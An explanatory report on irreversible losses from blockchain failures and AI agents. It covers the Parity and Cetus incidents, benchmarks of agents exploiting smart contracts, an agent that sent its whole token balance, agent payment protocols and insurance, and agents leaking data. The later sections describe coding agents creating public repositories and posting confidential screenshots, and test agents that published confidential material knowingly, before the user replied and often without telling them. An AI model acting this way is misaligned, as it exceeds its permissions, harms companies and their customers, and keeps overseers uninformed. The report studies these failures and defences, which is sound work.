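Parity Technologies, which develops Ethereum software, offered wallets that release money only when several owners sign. To save space, each wallet contained very little code of its own and passed every instruction to one shared contract, the library. Parity had written the library's address permanently into the wallets.

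Parity deployed this version of the library on 20 July 2017, one day after thieves exploited an earlier version, according to HackerNoon. Nobody ran the function that assigns the library an owner, so anyone could run it and claim ownership. A user on the code-sharing site GitHub pointed this out in early August and recommended that Parity run the function itself, as the law firm Proskauer recounts. Doing so would have taken one transaction. Parity decided to make the change in a later regular update, according to Finance Magnates' *Parity*.

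*Parity Multisig Wallet Bug Locks 513k ETH* (2017) gives a timeline for 6 November. At 2:33 pm UTC, a user called devops199 claimed ownership of the library contract. At 3:25 pm, the same user called its "kill" function, which deleted it. After that, no wallet that relied on the library could send money. Half an hour later, devops199 reported this on GitHub. Parity issued its first public warning at 7:51 pm, almost four and a half hours after the deletion.

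The freeze affected 513,774 ether in 587 wallets. HackerNoon valued the ether at about $154 million, while early estimates collected by Fortune (2017) ranged from $150 million to $280 million. Nobody had stolen it, and everyone could see whose it was. But the owners could not connect their wallets to a new library, so only a hard fork could release the ether. Developers proposed hard forks, including one to restore the deleted code, but none won enough support, and the owners bore the loss.

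Parity stopped deploying the wallets, ordered a security audit, and acknowledged that the freeze could not have happened without the library's kill function. The company had quickly issued a replacement after the first theft, but it contained a flaw that locked up a far larger sum. Parity had three months to make an easy repair and did not make it.

### The Cetus recovery

On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus. A faulty check for very large numbers, in an open-source library that Cetus used, let the thief deposit a few tokens, receive credit for an enormous amount and withdraw other customers' money. Cetus's staff noticed something odd within ten minutes and stopped trading, according to crypto.news. They also contacted Sui's validators, the operators who process its transactions, and the validators agreed to freeze the thief's accounts.

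By then the thief had moved about $61 million to Ethereum, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. The other $162 million, or 73%, was frozen on Sui. The freeze kept the thief from taking it, but the ordinary rules required the thief's signature to return it to the customers.

Cetus asked for a vote on changing the rules. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) explains that validators voted in proportion to their stake, the tokens they and their supporters had committed to the network. The Foundation excluded its own stake. Approval required a majority of the stake to take part and more of it to vote yes than no, so just over a quarter of the stake could have approved the change. The yes vote was 90.9%. The Defiant reports that less than 1% voted no, and the vote ended on 29 May after two days.

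The upgrade let a specified address act as the thief's accounts for two transactions, whose exact contents everyone could check in advance. The transactions moved the money to a wallet with six keys, any four of which could release it. Cetus, the Foundation and the security firm OtterSec held two keys each. OtterSec was to sign only if a payment matched the published plan. Cetus said it would cover the $61 million from its reserves and a loan from the Foundation. Customers were therefore supposed to get the frozen money back and be compensated for the rest.

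The exception was sensibly limited to these two transactions, but validators could write another one later. It also showed that a large majority of validators can move money on Sui without the owner's signature, and that they are willing to do so after a theft.

### Why the outcomes differed

Reversing a loss took time, but time alone was not enough. The DAO's attacker had to wait, which gave Ethereum's users a month to find a remedy that worked. Cetus had no waiting period, so its attacker moved 27% of the money out of reach in the time it took to organise a freeze. Parity's wallet owners had the most time, because their ether was stuck and a hard fork could have released it just as easily a year later. The lack of a deadline may even have hurt them, because other users could keep putting off a decision without losing anything themselves.

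The size of the loss relative to the network mattered more than its dollar value. The Parity freeze was about as large in dollars as the whole of The DAO, but The DAO was more than 20 times larger in ether. Over 22,000 accounts held The DAO's tokens, and its failure threatened the reputation of a network that was only a year old. The Parity freeze affected less than 1% of all ether and a few hundred wallets. Most users had little to gain from a fork, and they had just seen one split the network in two.

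How quickly each network could respond depended on how it was organised. Sui's validators could coordinate a freeze in time to catch most of the money, and a two-day vote was enough to change the rules. On Ethereum, thousands of people had to choose which software to run. Some newer systems give emergency powers to an even smaller group. *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes Funds After KelpDAO Exploit* (Miller, 2026) describes how the council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, froze about $71 million two days after a theft of around $292 million from the cryptocurrency service KelpDAO. The freeze caught only about a quarter of the money, so even a small council can be too slow to save most of it.

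People agreed most easily to reverse a loss when there was a thief. Taking money back from a thief hurts nobody else directly, and most people think it is fair. The Parity owners needed a favour from the whole network because of a company's mistake, and many users could reasonably worry that every careless developer would ask for the same. Three cases can't show how much each factor mattered, especially since the earlier DAO fork also influenced the Parity vote.

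### What AI agents can do against smart contracts

Smart contracts are well suited to testing AI agents because researchers can run the tests without risking real money. They copy a blockchain as it stood before a real theft and measure how much an agent manages to take from the copy.

In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes run by MATS and Anthropic, built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had an hour to find a flaw in a contract and write a program that profited from it. Together, ten models succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. The models' training data may have described some of these thefts, so the researchers also looked separately at thefts that happened after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Three models together still succeeded on 19 of those 34 contracts,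 worth up to $4.6 million, with two contracts accounting for 92% of that value.

The researchers then gave two models 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running one of the models, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, so the average profit was only $109 per flaw. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of one of the flawed contracts. Four days after the agents found that flaw, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

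OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test, built with the investment firm Paradigm, that uses 117 serious smart contract flaws from 40 security audits. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 71% of the flaws it faced, up from 33% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. Agents were worse at finding and fixing flaws. In the original results, which covered 120 flaws, the best detection rate was 45.6% and GPT-5.3-Codex fixed 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI noticed that agents looking for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one.

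OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells security audits, found that at least four supposedly serious vulnerabilities included in the test could not be exploited, and warned that models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 real incidents that happened after the models came out. The best agent detected 65% of the vulnerabilities, but none of 110 attempts produced a working theft. One of the researchers works for BlockSec, which also sells security services, so both critics have a commercial interest in showing that human auditors are still needed.

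Huang and colleagues got very different results in June 2026 with newer models. On average, their best agent obtained 43.7% of the original attacker's profit, for $2.39 per contract. Their test was easier in that they told the agent which function contained the flaw and what type of flaw it was, which Peng and colleagues did not. Some of the older thefts were probably also in the training data. The results are compatible if agents in early 2026 could exploit many flaws once someone pointed them out, but struggled to find and exploit flaws in unfamiliar code on their own. Much stronger models have come out since, so all these scores probably understate what an attacker can do now.

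### Faster attackers and the cancellation window

Cheap scanning mainly shortens the time before an attack. The DAO's users had eight days between the public warning and the theft, and Parity had about three months. Developers cannot count on that much time if many agents read every new contract. Developers publish the source code of most contracts so that users can check it, and *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) points out that attackers' agents also benefit from this. In the past, attackers could rarely justify weeks of expert work on a single contract, but at a dollar or two per scan, they no longer have to choose which contracts to examine.

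The time available to reverse a theft depends on what delays the money. An AI agent could not have shortened the delay in The DAO's code. It might well have moved more money out of reach than the thief at Cetus, who left 73% within the validators' reach. If an agent had moved everything to Ethereum before Cetus's staff noticed, the vote could not have recovered any of it.

Cheap attacks also lead to losses too small for anyone to reverse. In the scan of 2,849 contracts, finding each flaw cost about $1,738, so a contract holding less than that was hardly worth attacking. If scanning costs fall by 70%, the threshold drops to about $520. Users may change a blockchain's rules to recover $150 million, but no network will hold a vote to reverse a $520 theft, even if there are thousands of them.

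Developers can run the same scans before deploying a contract, when flaws are still easy to fix. Peng and colleagues found that all or nearly all agents detected 6 of their 22 real flaws, so a cheap scan could probably have prevented more than a quarter of those thefts. But no agent found more than 47.5% of the flaws in their larger set of audits, so a clean result can give false confidence. Defenders also have to check every warning, including the false ones, while an attacker needs only one profitable flaw.

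Another problem is that the code stays the same while the attackers' models improve. Suppose 100 new contracts each contain one flaw. Today's best agent finds 60 of the flaws, and the developers fix them before deployment. A year later, a better agent could find all 60 of those and 20 more. The audits have reduced the number of contracts open to attack from 80 to 20, but those 20 were safe from agents when their developers checked them. Agents have improved faster than this in SCONE-bench, where the share of recent flaws they could exploit rose from 2% to 56% in a year.

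A proxy would let developers repair those 20 contracts, provided they scan again before the attackers do. Agents cannot yet write the repairs reliably. In Huang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked the original attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% both blocked it and kept legitimate transactions working. The best agents managed both in about 23% of cases. A developer who installed such patches in a hurry could cause a freeze like Parity's.

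A delay on withdrawals protects against flaws that no audit has found. If Cetus had held large withdrawals for a day, its staff would have noticed the theft long before any money could leave. The delay would have to be triggered by total withdrawals across all accounts, since a thief can split a large withdrawal among many of them. Honest customers would then sometimes have to wait too, most likely during a market crash, when many of them try to withdraw at the same time.

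## An AI agent that paid out its whole token balance

A delay on large transfers would also have helped the owner of Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet. On 22 February 2026, the agent tried to give a stranger about $300 of its tokens but sent all of them, worth up to $450,000 on paper. As far as anyone knows, the stranger was a person, so only one side of the transaction was an AI agent. After the transfer, only the recipient could return the tokens.

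Nik Pash, the developer who created the agent, described the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he published as pashpashpash. He had given the agent a wallet holding $50,000, a Twitter account and permission to trade. It ran on OpenClaw, the same software as the agent that deleted a Meta director's emails. Strangers soon created a token named LOBSTAR after the agent, directed trading fees to its wallet and gave it 5% of the tokens. When people begged it for money online, the agent bought a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR, sent them the tokens and mocked them in public.

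### How the agent misread its balance

OpenClaw stores an agent's long-term notes in ordinary files, separate from its current conversation. When the conversation gets too long, the software prompts the agent to save anything important to the files and then summarises the older messages. That morning Pash found that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. Its conversation contained a tool name longer than 200 characters, and the company supplying the language model rejected every request that included it. OpenClaw could not summarise the conversation, because that also required a request to the model. Pash had to start a new session. The saving step had never run, because only an overlong conversation triggers it.

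The files preserved the agent's personality and its list of tools, but none recorded that the wallet already held about 52 million LOBSTAR. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It picked up the habit of sending tokens to beggars from them, but did not learn the size of its balance.

A user called treasure David then wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. SOL is the currency of the Solana blockchain, and 4 SOL was worth about $320. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and only then checked its balance. It mistook the 52 million tokens it found for the purchase and sent them all. At the price used in the highest valuations, $300 would have bought about 36,000 tokens, so the agent sent almost 1,500 times that amount.

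BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) also describes a rival explanation, that the agent confused 52,439 tokens, worth 4 SOL, with 52.4 million. Pash's explanation fits the transfer better. According to COIN360, blockchain records show that the agent sent its full balance in one transaction. A misplaced decimal point would have sent exactly that amount only if the balance happened to be 1,000 times the intended gift. Pash could also read the agent's logs, while outside observers mostly had to rely on the public ledger.

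### Checks that would have stopped the transfer

Pash suggests checking the balance before and after a transaction. The difference would have shown how many tokens the agent had just bought. The agent could also have read this number from the record of the purchase, or worked out how many tokens to send by dividing $320 by the current price.

These checks would have corrected the misread balance, but a decimal error in the final transfer could still have got past them. A limit of $500 per transfer would have stopped both mistakes if the wallet software enforced it and the agent could not change it. The limit would have to cover every token in the wallet at its current price. This is easy to get wrong, because most of the wallet's paper value was in a token that Pash had not bought or asked for.

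OpenClaw's developers had already fixed the fault with long tool names that caused this crash, but Pash was running an older version. Another kind of crash could still erase facts that the agent had not saved, since OpenClaw had no way to save them just before a crash. Pash does not mention adding any new limit on the agent's transfers.

### Why estimates of the loss differ

ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000, and the agent gave the same figure in its own post. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives $441,788, close to Pash's figure. These are all paper values, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by a recent price. The price moved a lot that day, so the use of prices from different times probably explains much of the gap.

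Whale Alert reports that the recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000, and BlockEden.xyz attributes the low figure to a lack of buyers. A common type of smart contract for trading tokens holds both dollars and tokens, and sets prices so that the two amounts, multiplied together, stay constant. If such a contract holds $50,000 and 5 million tokens, the price is one cent. Someone who sells it 50 million tokens, worth $500,000 on paper, receives only about $45,000 because the price falls steeply during the sale. Lobstar Wilde could not have sold its tokens at the paper price either, so it could probably have spent an amount much closer to $40,000 than to $450,000.

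The mistake attracted attention, and people began trading LOBSTAR more heavily. The agent's wallet received a fee from each trade. According to Pash, the token's total market value passed its earlier level within an hour, and the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

This was at most compensation, not a reversal, because the 52 million tokens stayed with the recipient and whoever bought them from him. The money came from traders who had no part in the mistake and no duty to make up for it. The owner of an agent that sent $300,000 in ordinary dollars to the wrong company could not expect anything similar.

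### What an x402 payment records

If the recipient had been an AI agent, it could have sold the tokens or spent them on another agent's services within seconds, before Pash noticed anything wrong. Agents already have a standard way to make such payments, a protocol called x402. Coinbase counts more than 100 million transactions through its own x402 service, but this total does not show how often one AI agent paid another, because the x402 project describes its users as apps and programming interfaces as well as AI agents. Coinbase has since handed the protocol to a foundation that started in April 2026 with forty member organisations.

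In the x402 protocol's basic scheme, "exact", the buyer signs a payment whose amount is fixed in advance. Under the specification, the signature covers the payer's and recipient's addresses, the amount, the time limits, and the safeguard against reuse from the hotel example. After settlement, the seller returns a reference to the transaction on the blockchain. The signature proves that someone with the wallet's key approved the payment, but it does not cover what the buyer was supposed to receive or what the owner had told the agent to buy.

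The facilitator checks the payment against the seller's terms but has no information about the owner's wishes, and the specification leaves budgets to whoever builds the buyer's software. An agent could also make the decimal mistake that some people suspected in the Lobstar Wilde case. The specification's sample price is 10000, which means one cent, because the payment token USDC is counted in millionths of a dollar. Under another scheme, "upto", the buyer signs a maximum and the seller charges for what was used. An agent that carelessly sets too high a maximum then depends on the seller to charge correctly.

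Sellers can add signed offers and receipts, which x402's documentation recommends for audits and disputes. A buyer could use them to prove that a seller had promised current hotel prices and delivered last year's. They are off by default in Coinbase's software, and the protocol does not include a way to have the evidence judged.

### Refunds through escrow

The exact scheme has no built-in refund. *Scheme: authCapture* describes a newer scheme that can first place the buyer's money in escrow, where a third party or a smart contract holds it until certain conditions are met. After the seller delivers, an authoriser, which can be the facilitator or a smart contract, can release the payment to the seller or return it to the buyer. If it does neither before a deadline, the buyer can take the money back. The authoriser can also refund a released payment until a second deadline.

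While the money is in escrow, the authoriser can return it to the buyer without taking anything back from the seller. This is an improvement over a refund that depends on the seller's goodwill, but how well it protects the buyer depends on who the authoriser is. A neutral service could examine a bad price table and return the payment, while an authoriser working for the seller could release the money as soon as the table had been sent. The scheme also has a version that pays the seller immediately and allows only later refunds.

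In Coinbase's *payment sessions*, which agents can pay through x402, a passed deadline blocks only the action it governs. The session keeps its status until someone cancels it or releases the hold, so a developer who assumes that an expired hold will clear itself could leave a customer's money tied up.

### What AP2 adds

AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by AI agents, deals mainly with whether the owner authorised a purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two signed documents, or mandates, one for what the agent is buying and one for the payment. The merchant signs the final order, and both mandates contain a digital fingerprint of that order, so a later change to the price or the goods would be detectable.

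If the owner is present, they approve the exact order. Otherwise, they sign limits in advance, such as spending up to $5 on current hotel prices within the next hour. The agent then signs the final order with its own key, and the merchant and the company providing the payment details must check the order against the limits using ordinary code, without a language model. The owner must also give their approval on a screen that no language model controls, because a faulty agent might otherwise misdescribe what they are signing.

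An agent that tried to spend $50 under this mandate would fail the check before any money moved. It could still buy a useless table for $4 if the limits didn't rule that out. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, makes a related point when she writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge" in a 2026 opinion piece for Fortune, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*

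The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves dispute handling to others. This made sense for the first version of AP2, which concentrated on methods such as credit and debit cards that already have dispute procedures. An owner who used AP2 with an irreversible blockchain payment would have good evidence of what went wrong but no procedure for getting the money back. The current version also does not define how an owner's limits carry over if their shopping agent passes its authority to a second agent.

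### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, or ARS, to settle who pays when an agent fails. The team includes researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and several universities, as well as the founder of T54 Labs, the startup that publishes the standard's code.

Under ARS, if an agent is only writing a report, the customer can lose no more than the fee, so the fee stays in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work. If the agent needs the customer's money to do the job, as in a currency exchange, escrow cannot protect that money because the agent has to use it before anyone can check the result. The customer can then buy cover from an underwriter, a company that takes on the risk of a loss in return for a premium.

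In the paper's example, Andy asks his AI agent to have $10 changed into Canadian dollars. His agent negotiates a $2 fee with a second agent that provides the service. The underwriter asks Andy for a $0.20 premium and the provider for $1 of collateral, which the provider loses if it causes a covered failure. If the provider refuses to post the collateral, the job can go ahead only if Andy personally accepts the full risk. Once the cover is in place, Andy's agent and either Andy or the underwriter must approve the release of the $10. The provider then exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt, and the evaluator decides whether the provider did what the agreement required.

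Suppose the provider instead sends the $10 to a stranger, who keeps it. Andy gets his fee back from escrow and makes a claim. If the policy covers the full $10, $1 comes from the collateral and the underwriter pays the other $9.

| | Gain or loss without cover | Gain or loss with cover |
|---|---|---|
| Andy | −$10.00 | −$0.20 |
| Provider | $0 | −$1.00 |
| Underwriter | $0 | −$8.80 |
| Stranger | +$10.00 | +$10.00 |

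Insurance moves almost all of Andy's loss to the underwriter and the provider, but the stranger has the $10 either way. If the provider had published Andy's bank records instead, they would still be public after a payout.

The premium depends on how often the provider fails. With $9 at risk and a premium of $0.20, the underwriter breaks even, before other costs, if about one job in 45 ends in a total loss.

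### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 simulated jobs. On average, 15% of the jobs failed, and a failed job lost all the money involved. Without insurance, customers' total losses would have averaged about $84,000 under the distributions the researchers chose. Customers bought cover if they thought their expected loss was larger than the premium. Providers became less willing to take part as the collateral rose, and when one refused, half of the customers went ahead uninsured.

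With premiums set equal to the expected loss and a perfect estimate of the risk, customers bought cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss fell by 61%. The underwriter lost $1,412, but a 10% markup on the premium produced a profit of $3,419. At a 100% markup, customers bought cover for only 12.6% of jobs, and their average loss fell by only 24%. The number of failures fell by 12–23%, because the collateral requirement stopped some risky jobs from going ahead.

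The 61% figure overstates how much customers benefited from insurance, because it leaves out the premiums they paid. An underwriter that charges exactly the expected loss pays out about as much as it collects, so customers' premiums funded most of the reimbursements, and the providers' collateral funded some. Insurance still protected customers against a large individual loss, which is the usual reason to buy it.

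Customers' losses fell the most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter failed to recognise any of the risk, because cover was then almost free and customers used it for 82% of jobs. But the underwriter lost $67,483, and the simulation let it keep paying claims with money it did not have. A real underwriter would have gone bankrupt and left later customers without protection.

The simulated jobs also failed independently of one another, which seems unrealistic for agents that share a language model. Suppose an underwriter insures 10,000 jobs worth $100 each, and each has a 1% chance of failing. It expects claims of $10,000, and charging $12,000 in total would cover the actual claims about 98% of the time. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of a faulty update making every job fail. The expected claims are still $10,000, but if the faulty update happens, the underwriter owes $1 million.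 MakerDAO's auctions failed for a similar reason, when bots that were supposed to compete all had problems during the same market crash.

Hua and colleagues did not try to match their simulation to real failure rates, and they think pricing the risk is harder than building the payment system. Some harms, such as a loss of privacy, have no agreed price. Financial losses can also be hard to value. An underwriter insuring Lobstar Wilde's tokens would have had to decide whether it owed Pash $40,000 or $450,000.

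### Who pays under current law

An AI agent cannot be held responsible for a loss, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains, so the loss has to fall on a person or a company. Under US law, when an agent makes a disastrous trade, the loss often stays with the customer. Lichtenberg's *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026) says that at present nobody has to repay the customer, which is a little too strong.

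Suppose a consumer tells an agent to buy a camera for at most $300, and it buys one for $900. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's guide to the US rules, suggests that the answer depends first on how the agent paid:

- For a debit card or an electronic transfer from a bank account, the law presumes that the consumer authorised the payment, because they gave the agent their account credentials. This holds even if the agent ignored the $300 limit.
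- For a credit card, the payment counts as authorised if the agent merely appeared to have authority, which it arguably did. The consumer can still dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. If they succeed, the merchant usually bears the loss.
- For a wire transfer, or a payment by a business, the order generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the payment.

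The customer has a better case against the bank if they had already told the bank that the agent no longer had permission, or if the bank broke its own security procedure.

The credit card rule also creates a risk for honest merchants, because a consumer who simply dislikes the camera may claim it was not what they had agreed to buy. Merchants can also face disputes over whether the agent had authority to make the purchase. Large merchants can pass the risk of authority disputes by contract to the company running the agent, but Goodwin expects small ones will often lack the bargaining power.

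It is much less clear whether the consumer can recover the extra $600 from the agent's provider. No US statute deals with this directly, so a court would look at what the consumer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A signed AP2 mandate with a $300 limit would be strong evidence. Visa now requires companies that offer such agents to verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records, but following these rules does not protect a provider from a customer's claim.

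Citi, PNC and Citizens tell customers that they are liable for what AI agents do with their accounts, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to their customers. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026).

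The attorney's view is persuasive when the instruction was clear, because the provider can correct the software for every customer and has more reason to do so if it pays for the failures. It is weaker when the customer left something unsaid. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching every stated preference, but with a one-hour connection in which the traveller has to clear customs and recheck their bags. The traveller could argue that any instruction to book a flight includes the condition that a person can catch it. The provider could reply that the traveller never set a minimum connection time. A court might eventually award the price of the ticket, but the traveller would already have missed the flight.

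## Company screenshots that AI agents made public

Most of the losses so far were money, which somebody could in principle repay. Leaked information is harder to undo, because paying its owner does not make anyone forget it. In September 2026, the security company Glow reported that AI agents had posted more than 13,000 internal company images on public web pages. They were coding agents, which write and change software for a developer, and they were trying to show their work to people, not to other agents.

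Glow's *PixelLeak* traces the leaks to a missing feature in GitHub's command-line tool. The tool could not attach images to the pages where developers review each other's changes on the code-sharing site. When a change affects what users see, reviewers want pictures from before and after. A person can add these in a web browser, but coding agents work through typed commands. Many agents instead put the pictures in a public repository, a project folder that anyone can open, and linked to it from the private review page.

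Glow reproduced the behaviour with the coding agent Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model. A developer asked it to change the colour of a header in a private version of the game Minesweeper and to show the result. The agent worked out that the review page could not display images from a private repository, and it believed it should not add extra files to the project. It decided that the only way to meet both conditions was "to host the PNGs elsewhere", and created a public repository for them. Nobody had told it that the pictures had to stay inside the company, a rule that a human developer would probably have taken for granted.

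Other agents used gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations were running it, and at several large ones the agent had found the tool on its own. Gitshot's documentation warns that the repository is public, as Heaton (2026) notes in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*.

In early July, agents at one software vendor began posting screenshots publicly. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a reusable set of instructions, and were applying it to every development task. They uploaded over 1,000 screenshots and recordings, along with summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. In a sense, the agents learned the wrong lesson from experience, because the reviewers got their pictures and nobody noticed a failure.

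### How many companies were affected

Glow counted images in more than 900 repositories, from developers at over 300 organisations. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, gives the exact number of organisations as 343, an average of about 38 images each. In 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's own username, so a security team that checked only the company's GitHub account would have missed the images. Software that scans for leaked secrets usually reads text and would miss a password in a picture.

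Some of the information belonged to customers. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent posted a utility company's billing records after checking a fix to a billing screen. Screenshots from a financial services firm showed a withdrawal screen for a named client. These customers had not chosen the agent and could not delete the images. Markovic (2026) writes in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that Glow did not name the organisations. Customers therefore cannot tell from the report whether their records were posted.

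Glow sells software that controls what AI agents can do, and Heaton points out that the company has not published how it found or counted the images. The news site The Hacker News independently checked part of the story. It counted roughly 130 public repositories made by gitshot and found in the tool's code that it posts images publicly by default. This count fits Glow's figure of over 100 accounts that leaked work through gitshot, but 130 is only about 14% of 900, so most of the total depends on Glow's count. Nobody is known to have misused the images, although a competitor who had downloaded one would have little reason to disclose it.

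Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that another security firm, Red Access, found a larger number of publicly accessible files and apps built with AI coding tools. The firm counted 380,000, of which about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Many were internal tools that employees without security training had published, so these leaks may reflect people's choices more than agents'.

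### What changed afterwards

GitHub released a fix on 1 September, before Glow published. Version 2.99.0 of its command-line tool added a way to attach an image directly to a review. Removing the need for the workaround is probably more reliable than telling every agent not to use it. But companies have to install the new version, and the feature does not work on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run themselves. An agent that still loads an old skill may also keep posting images publicly until somebody deletes the instructions. It is unclear how much the leaks have decreased since the release.

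The update also left the existing images online. Glow began notifying organisations on 9 September, and the manufacturer's screenshots were still public when Glow contacted it. An employer cannot delete a repository in an employee's personal account, so it has to ask the employee or GitHub to do it. Glow advises companies to check the accounts of former employees, who may be slow to respond.

Heaton recommends requiring a person's approval for any step that makes something public, and enforcing this through the agent's permissions. Most company developers rarely create public repositories, so the extra step would add little work.

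### Approval that came too late

An approval rule is much weaker when it relies on the agent to ask. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes a simulation in which the data security company Cyberhaven tested this. Agents running on five AI models had to write and publish a report on six months of product performance. Their source material included board papers and customer data marked as confidential. If an agent asked for permission, the simulated user told it to use its own judgement.

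Confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, leaked it in 57 of 60 runs, and the other two models leaked it in 30 of 40. The agents often recognised that the material was confidential and published it anyway. In 69 of the 87 leaks, the agent never mentioned the material to the user. In 54 of the 87, it published before the user had replied at all, so even a user who refused every request could have prevented at most 33 leaks.

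The 87% figure comes from one task in one simulated company, where the agents had both confidential files and permission to publish, so it does not estimate how often agents leak in real companies. People reviewed 29 of the runs, confirmed that confidential information had become public in all of them, and agreed with the automated classification in 26. Cyberhaven has a commercial interest in the result, though it did not include its own product for controlling agents in the test.

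Glow's findings, by contrast, come from real companies, but they give no failure rate because nobody knows how many times agents handled screenshots safely. Together, the two reports make it fairly clear that agents with permission to publish will sometimes publish confidential material without an attacker's help, though they don't show how common this is.

### Why deleting a file does not undo a disclosure

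GitHub keeps earlier versions of a project. In the Minesweeper test, the agent tied the screenshots to one fixed version of the public repository. If the developer had deleted them from the latest version, anyone with a link to the earlier one could still have opened them.

Deleting the whole repository would have removed the original, but other people may have copied it to their own accounts or computers. Search engines can keep stored copies, and automated programs collect public code in bulk. The developer has no list of these copies and no authority to delete them. Glow advises companies to ask anyone with a copy to remove it, which may work with a search engine or an honest researcher but not with a thief.

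A company cannot make information private again once an outsider has seen it, and often cannot tell whether anyone has. The earliest images from the software vendor may have been public for about two months before Glow began sending notices. A program that checked for new images once a day would have had more than 60 chances to copy them. Heaton advises assuming that somebody has copied any public screenshot. A tool that selects which agent actions need approval could easily miss this risk if it classified creating a repository as reversible because the owner can delete it.

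### Passwords, customer records and plans

If a screenshot shows a password or an access key, the company has to replace it before someone uses it. Suppose a thief finds a leaked key after one hour and uses it to run up $200 of computing charges per hour. Replacing the key after five hours stops further charges, but the company has already lost $800. If the thief also used the key to download customer records, replacing the key does not get the records back.

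Companies also have to notice that a key has leaked. eSecurity Planet's *28,000 Exposed Git Repositories Found Leaking Credentials* (2026) reports that the security firm Intruder scanned 3.5 million web hosts and found 28,000 exposed repositories, containing more than 400 access keys for Amazon's cloud service and 107 for the payment company Stripe. Credentials in these repositories were still active, so their owners had not replaced them, presumably because they did not know about the leak. The scan does not show how many of these leaks involved AI agents.

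A leak at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, exposed some information that could be replaced and some that could not. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that a badly configured database exposed 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, according to longform.social. Moltbook could cancel the tokens and issue new ones, and the owners of the email addresses could change them with some trouble, but there is no similar fix for the messages.

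Some information becomes less sensitive with time. A screenshot of an unreleased feature may help a competitor for a few months, but it is no longer secret once the feature comes out. A medical diagnosis can remain sensitive for the rest of the patient's life.

### What agents tell each other

The Moltbook messages leaked through a faulty database, but an agent can also disclose too much by writing to another agent. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent another agent a patient's complete medical record to get an appointment checked. The confirmation it then gave its user contained nothing sensitive.

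El Yagoubi and colleagues built 1,000 simulated tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task gave the agents 29 sensitive pieces of information, but they needed only about three. The researchers ran the tasks on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. They counted a leak whenever information the task did not require appeared in the final output, a message between the agents or their shared memory. After excluding a few failed runs, they had 4,979 pairs of results.

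| Where the information appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | none sent | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | not used | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Adding a second agent made the final output cleaner but increased the total number of runs with a leak. The researchers acknowledge that their wording of the two-agent tasks may partly explain the cleaner output.

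In 41.7% of all two-agent runs, a message or the shared memory contained a leak but the final output did not. Since 68.9% of runs had a leak somewhere, a check of final outputs would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that such a check misses 41.7% of violations, which is too low because 41.7% is a share of all runs, including those without a leak.

A check on the final output misses leaks in messages between agents because it covers only what the user receives. By then, the second agent has already read the message. In a smaller test without attacks, filtering final outputs cut leaks in them from 48% to 1% but left the rate in messages and memory at 31%. Telling the agents to protect privacy cut output leaks to 19%, but reduced leaks in messages and memory only to 29%.

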